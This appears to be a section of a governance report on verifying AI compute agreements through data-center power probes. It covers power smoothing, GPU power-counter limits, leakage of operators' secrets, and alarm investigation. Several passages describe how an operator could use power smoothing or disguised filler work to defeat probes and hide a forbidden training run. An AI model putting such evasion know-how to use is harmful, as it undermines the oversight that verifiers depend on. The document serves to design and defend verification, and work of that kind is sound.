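*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the Phoenix trial, which divided jobs into four classes that allowed average slowdowns of 0, 10, 25 and 50 percent. The software then limited the GPUs' power, paused jobs or gave them fewer GPUs. In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job exceeded its limit. The agreed slowdowns were generous, though, so some jobs could slow substantially and still stay within their limits.

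*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the London cluster met more than 200 power targets over five days, although the software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish. A verifier would need a cluster to respond to surprise orders. The researchers also compared the GPUs' own readings with those from rack meters, whereas the Phoenix team measured power only through the GPUs' software.

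Neither result transfers directly to a site filled by one training run, because the clusters ran many small jobs and the software could save power by slowing the least urgent ones. A 30 percent cut was also only 39 kilowatts in London, but would be 150 megawatts at the 10,000-rack site, not far below the swings in the Florida incident. The trials support using large signals on single racks or small clusters, and small, slow signals across a whole site.

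### When power smoothing hides the signal

Operators have good reasons to remove the power swings that a verifier might want to see. Meta's engineers run dummy calculations on each GPU to fill the dips in power when the main job pauses, and scale them back when it resumes. This slowed the main job by less than 3 percent and removed the training pulses from the power curve of a region-scale cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software.

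NVIDIA's GB200 can also do this in hardware by holding a GPU's power above a set floor of up to 90 percent of its rated maximum. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, this setting increased energy use by 10.5 percent. Oracle expects the feature to wear out after one or two years. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable for a GPU that typically serves five years, but say they will know more from experience with real training.

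Smoothing can defeat a probe. If the verifier pauses a rack's work to lower its power, dummy work may immediately replace it, or a power floor can block the reduction. A battery with a 30-second time constant would let through about 95 percent of the power swing in a ten-minute cycle but only 5 percent in a ten-second one. The verifier should use slow changes, or have the operator switch smoothing off on the probed rack and then check on the meter that it is off.

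Smoothing could also hide a forbidden training run. The only effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated increased a small test model's computation by at least 93 percent, whereas Meta's smoother may remove much of the same rhythm with an increase of under 3 percent. Nobody seems to have tested the detector on smoothed power, and it might still find faint traces. But moving the meter closer wouldn't recover the rhythm, as it could if a battery did the smoothing, because the dummy work runs on the GPUs themselves.

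An operator could also present hidden work as smoothing, because the filler doesn't have to be dummy work. Choukse and colleagues note that it could be a useful low-priority job, though such a job takes longer to switch on and off. The operator would have to declare the filler and let the verifier check it like any other work, since the verifier can't simply ban smoothing that the utility may require.

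### What the power counters miss

The GPU's own power readings limit how short a probe can be. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that the A100 and H100 measured power only 25 percent of the time. The reported power for a 325-millisecond program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when it ran. The readings were accurate to within 5 percent, or 35 watts at a draw of 700 watts, whereas NVIDIA stated 5 watts.

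Newer software doesn't remove the limit. *PowerSensor3* (2025) reports that even "instantaneous" readings from NVIDIA GPUs change only about ten times a second. The ordinary reading averages power over a second, which *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes as too coarse for short bursts of work. Rack power supplies at Meta also average over a second, and the system records a value every few seconds. Those values were consistently too high, so the engineers corrected them using more accurate sensors at the panels.

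A burst that adds 500 watts for a tenth of a second raises a one-second average by only 50 watts, which is little more than the counter's error. Each level of a power pattern should therefore last several seconds, so a one-minute probe can fit perhaps six to ten levels.

These gaps can also cause false alarms. If a GPU does a short burst of work while its counter isn't measuring, an external meter will record power that the GPU doesn't report, even though nobody has falsified the data. Comparing total energy over the whole probe is safer than comparing individual readings.

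### What probes reveal about the work

Probes can leak an operator's legitimate secrets. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, larger language models delayed the hash puzzles more, so someone who collected enough answer times could estimate the size of the model the GPU was running. Power readings can reveal how long each training step takes, and the software in the London trial built a library of recognizable power signatures for individual jobs.

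The verifier's program is also a risk because it runs on the same chips as the operator's models. One safeguard would be to use a fixed program that both sides have examined and let the verifier choose only a random seed. The program could also hold each answer until the deadline, so it reveals only whether the GPU finished in time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that both sides vet the monitoring devices and that the analysis remain confidential. For instance, a sealed device could compare the meter readings with the expected pattern and send the verifier only "pass" or "fail". This protects the operator but makes alarms harder to investigate. The device could store the detailed readings encrypted for a few weeks and release them only after an alarm and with both sides' consent.

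### Investigating an alarm

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls an unusual observation an anomaly if it could result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of equipment, or if it prevents inspectors from ruling these out. An anomaly needs an explanation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. At a data center, a late answer, telemetry without the ordered pattern, a broken seal or a refused probe could also count as an anomaly.

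After a failed probe, the verifier should first save the records and check its own clock and meter with a staged event. It should then immediately repeat the probe on the same rack and on others that share its panel. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1 percent of probes, requiring two failures in a row would reduce them from three a day to about 11 a year.

In practice, a damaged GPU will fail both probes, and a dishonest operator who knows about the first alarm will answer the second probe honestly. The verifier therefore shouldn't discard the first alarm when the repeat passes, but can keep a running count of alarms. Over 30 days with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an honest site would produce about 90 alarms, give or take 10, while a site with 100 false racks would produce about 180 if the probes always detected them. This comparison is useful only if the verifier knows the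 normal false-alarm rate well, for example from tests on identical hardware under its own control.

Next, the operator explains the anomaly with maintenance records and the failure reports it filed before the probe. If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors visit the rack to check its seals, power cables and serial numbers, and a trusted facility reruns some of the work the operator declared for that period. The inspectors and the facility have to act quickly because an operator can delete a hidden job in minutes, although it can't delete power readings the verifier already has.

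An operator may also refuse access, perhaps to protect trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating a refusal to cooperate either as a presumed violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or as a procedural violation in its own right. Even an honest operator would have reason to resist so strict a rule if there were 1,100 false alarms a year, but the rule would be much easier to accept if there were only 11.
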